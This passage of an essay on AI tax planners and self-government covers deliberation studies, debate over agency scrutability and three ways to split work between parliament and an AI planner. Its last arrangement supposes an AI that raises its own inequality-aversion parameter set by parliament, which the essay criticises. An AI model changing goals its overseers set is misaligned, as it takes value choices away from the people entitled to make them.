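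The Kentucky participants volunteered, so they may not have been typical residents. They also didn't have to say who should pay for the ideas they liked, and 80 percent agreement would be much rarer on a tax schedule.

Politicians can use AI to hear from more people. *Synthetic political actors* examines ten AI-driven candidates and parties, including Takahiro Anno's campaign in Japan. Anno used AI to collect voters' concerns on a large scale, not to replace human judgment, and won a seat in the upper house in 2025.

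Using AI to run discussions may put some people off. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by people and expected it to be worse. Their willingness depended partly on their attitudes to AI. If people who distrust AI stay away, an AI-run discussion about an AI planner would leave out many of the planner's likely opponents.

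### Whether AI opens agencies to scrutiny

Citizens who have agreed on a goal still need to check how the government pursues it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap", in which governments need expertise to deal with complicated problems, but that expertise makes their decisions harder for courts, legislators and the public to understand. Procedures meant to solve this have themselves become a burden. Changing one number in the American standard for fine-particle pollution took three years and 700,000 public comments, and the published explanation ran to 200 pages.

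Caputo thinks AI could offer a solution by letting outsiders easily question a huge official record and find the assumptions on which a decision depends. The law would also have to change. Agencies would keep a file on the purpose, testing and versions of each AI system they used. An update that in effect amended a rule would require a new public procedure. Courts would defer to an agency because it had audited its AI properly, rather than simply because of its expertise.

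In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, a response to a related essay by Caputo, Broughel (2026) thinks the main problem is officials' incentives rather than a lack of information. An agency that has already made up its mind could use AI to write a more impressive justification for the same decision.

Broughel adds that AI could make public comments less useful. A detailed comment used to take money and knowledge to write, which suggested that the sender had a stake in the rule and something worth saying. Now that anyone can produce one with little of either, agencies may stop taking them seriously. Even before generative AI, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 repeal of internet regulations were fake.

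In a note published with the reply, Caputo accepts that agencies might stage "scrutability theater" and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But Congress, courts and the public could use AI to examine agencies without relying on the agencies' own explanations.

Caputo's answer is stronger for a tax planner than for most government decisions, because anyone with the objective, the simulator and the planner can repeat the search and check whether the ministry's schedule scores highest. Repeating the search would not reveal whether officials had picked the objective to get a schedule they already wanted, so the ministry would still have to commit to the objective in advance.

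### Three ways to divide the work

Whether a planner weakens self-government depends on which decisions people still make themselves. The table applies two premises to three possible arrangements. One premise, from the authorship argument, is that citizens get no reasons to weigh, and the other, from Sætra, is that people choose the values.

| Arrangement | Do citizens lack reasons to weigh? | Do people choose the values? |
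|---|---|---|
| The AI proposes tax rates and parliament votes on them | No, if parliament sees and debates alternatives | Yes |
| Parliament sets the goal and the AI sets the rates | Not for the goal, but largely for the rates | Yes |
| The AI revises its own goal | Yes | No |

Suppose the planner proposes a middle tax rate of 43 percent, and parliament debates and votes on it. Members can supply the reasons the planner lacks. This also answers Estlund's question, because the right to impose the rate comes from the vote, not the planner's expertise. The authorship argument therefore fails, unless members approve whatever the planner proposes. Danaher warns that people who supervise a system they can't interpret may be unable to second-guess it. Parliament would be better prepared if the opposition could use the planner to produce a rival schedule for the same debate.

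Now suppose parliament chooses the welfare weights, and the tax rates the planner computes each January take effect without a vote. This resembles Sætra's technocracy. Citizens authored the goal, but they had no chance to weigh the reasons for a rate of 43 percent. They lose less if the law keeps the rates within narrow limits. If the planner can choose any rate, citizens have authored little more than a formula. Lafont's standard would also require parliament to understand the results well enough to know when to step in. Rousseau would have been stricter, since he allowed governments to apply laws to particular cases but not to make general rules, and a tax rate is a general rule.

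In the last arrangement, parliament sets an inequality aversion of 1.2, and the planner later raises it to 1.4 because it infers from its data that people have come to care more about equality. In the society of four, that change replaces the unequal plan with the equal one. Nobody has debated the change, so the authorship argument applies in full. Sætra's defense does not apply, because it leaves the choice of values to people and here the planner made that choice.

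Measured opinions, like predicted votes, are not decisions, even if the planner is following public opinion, perhaps more closely than parliament does, as a supporter could argue. Parliament could also pass a law that allows the planner to revise its goal, but the law's democratic authors could not have weighed the reasons for a goal that did not yet exist. It would be better for the planner to report the apparent change in opinion, which would then trigger a vote in parliament or a citizens' assembly on whether to adopt 1.4.
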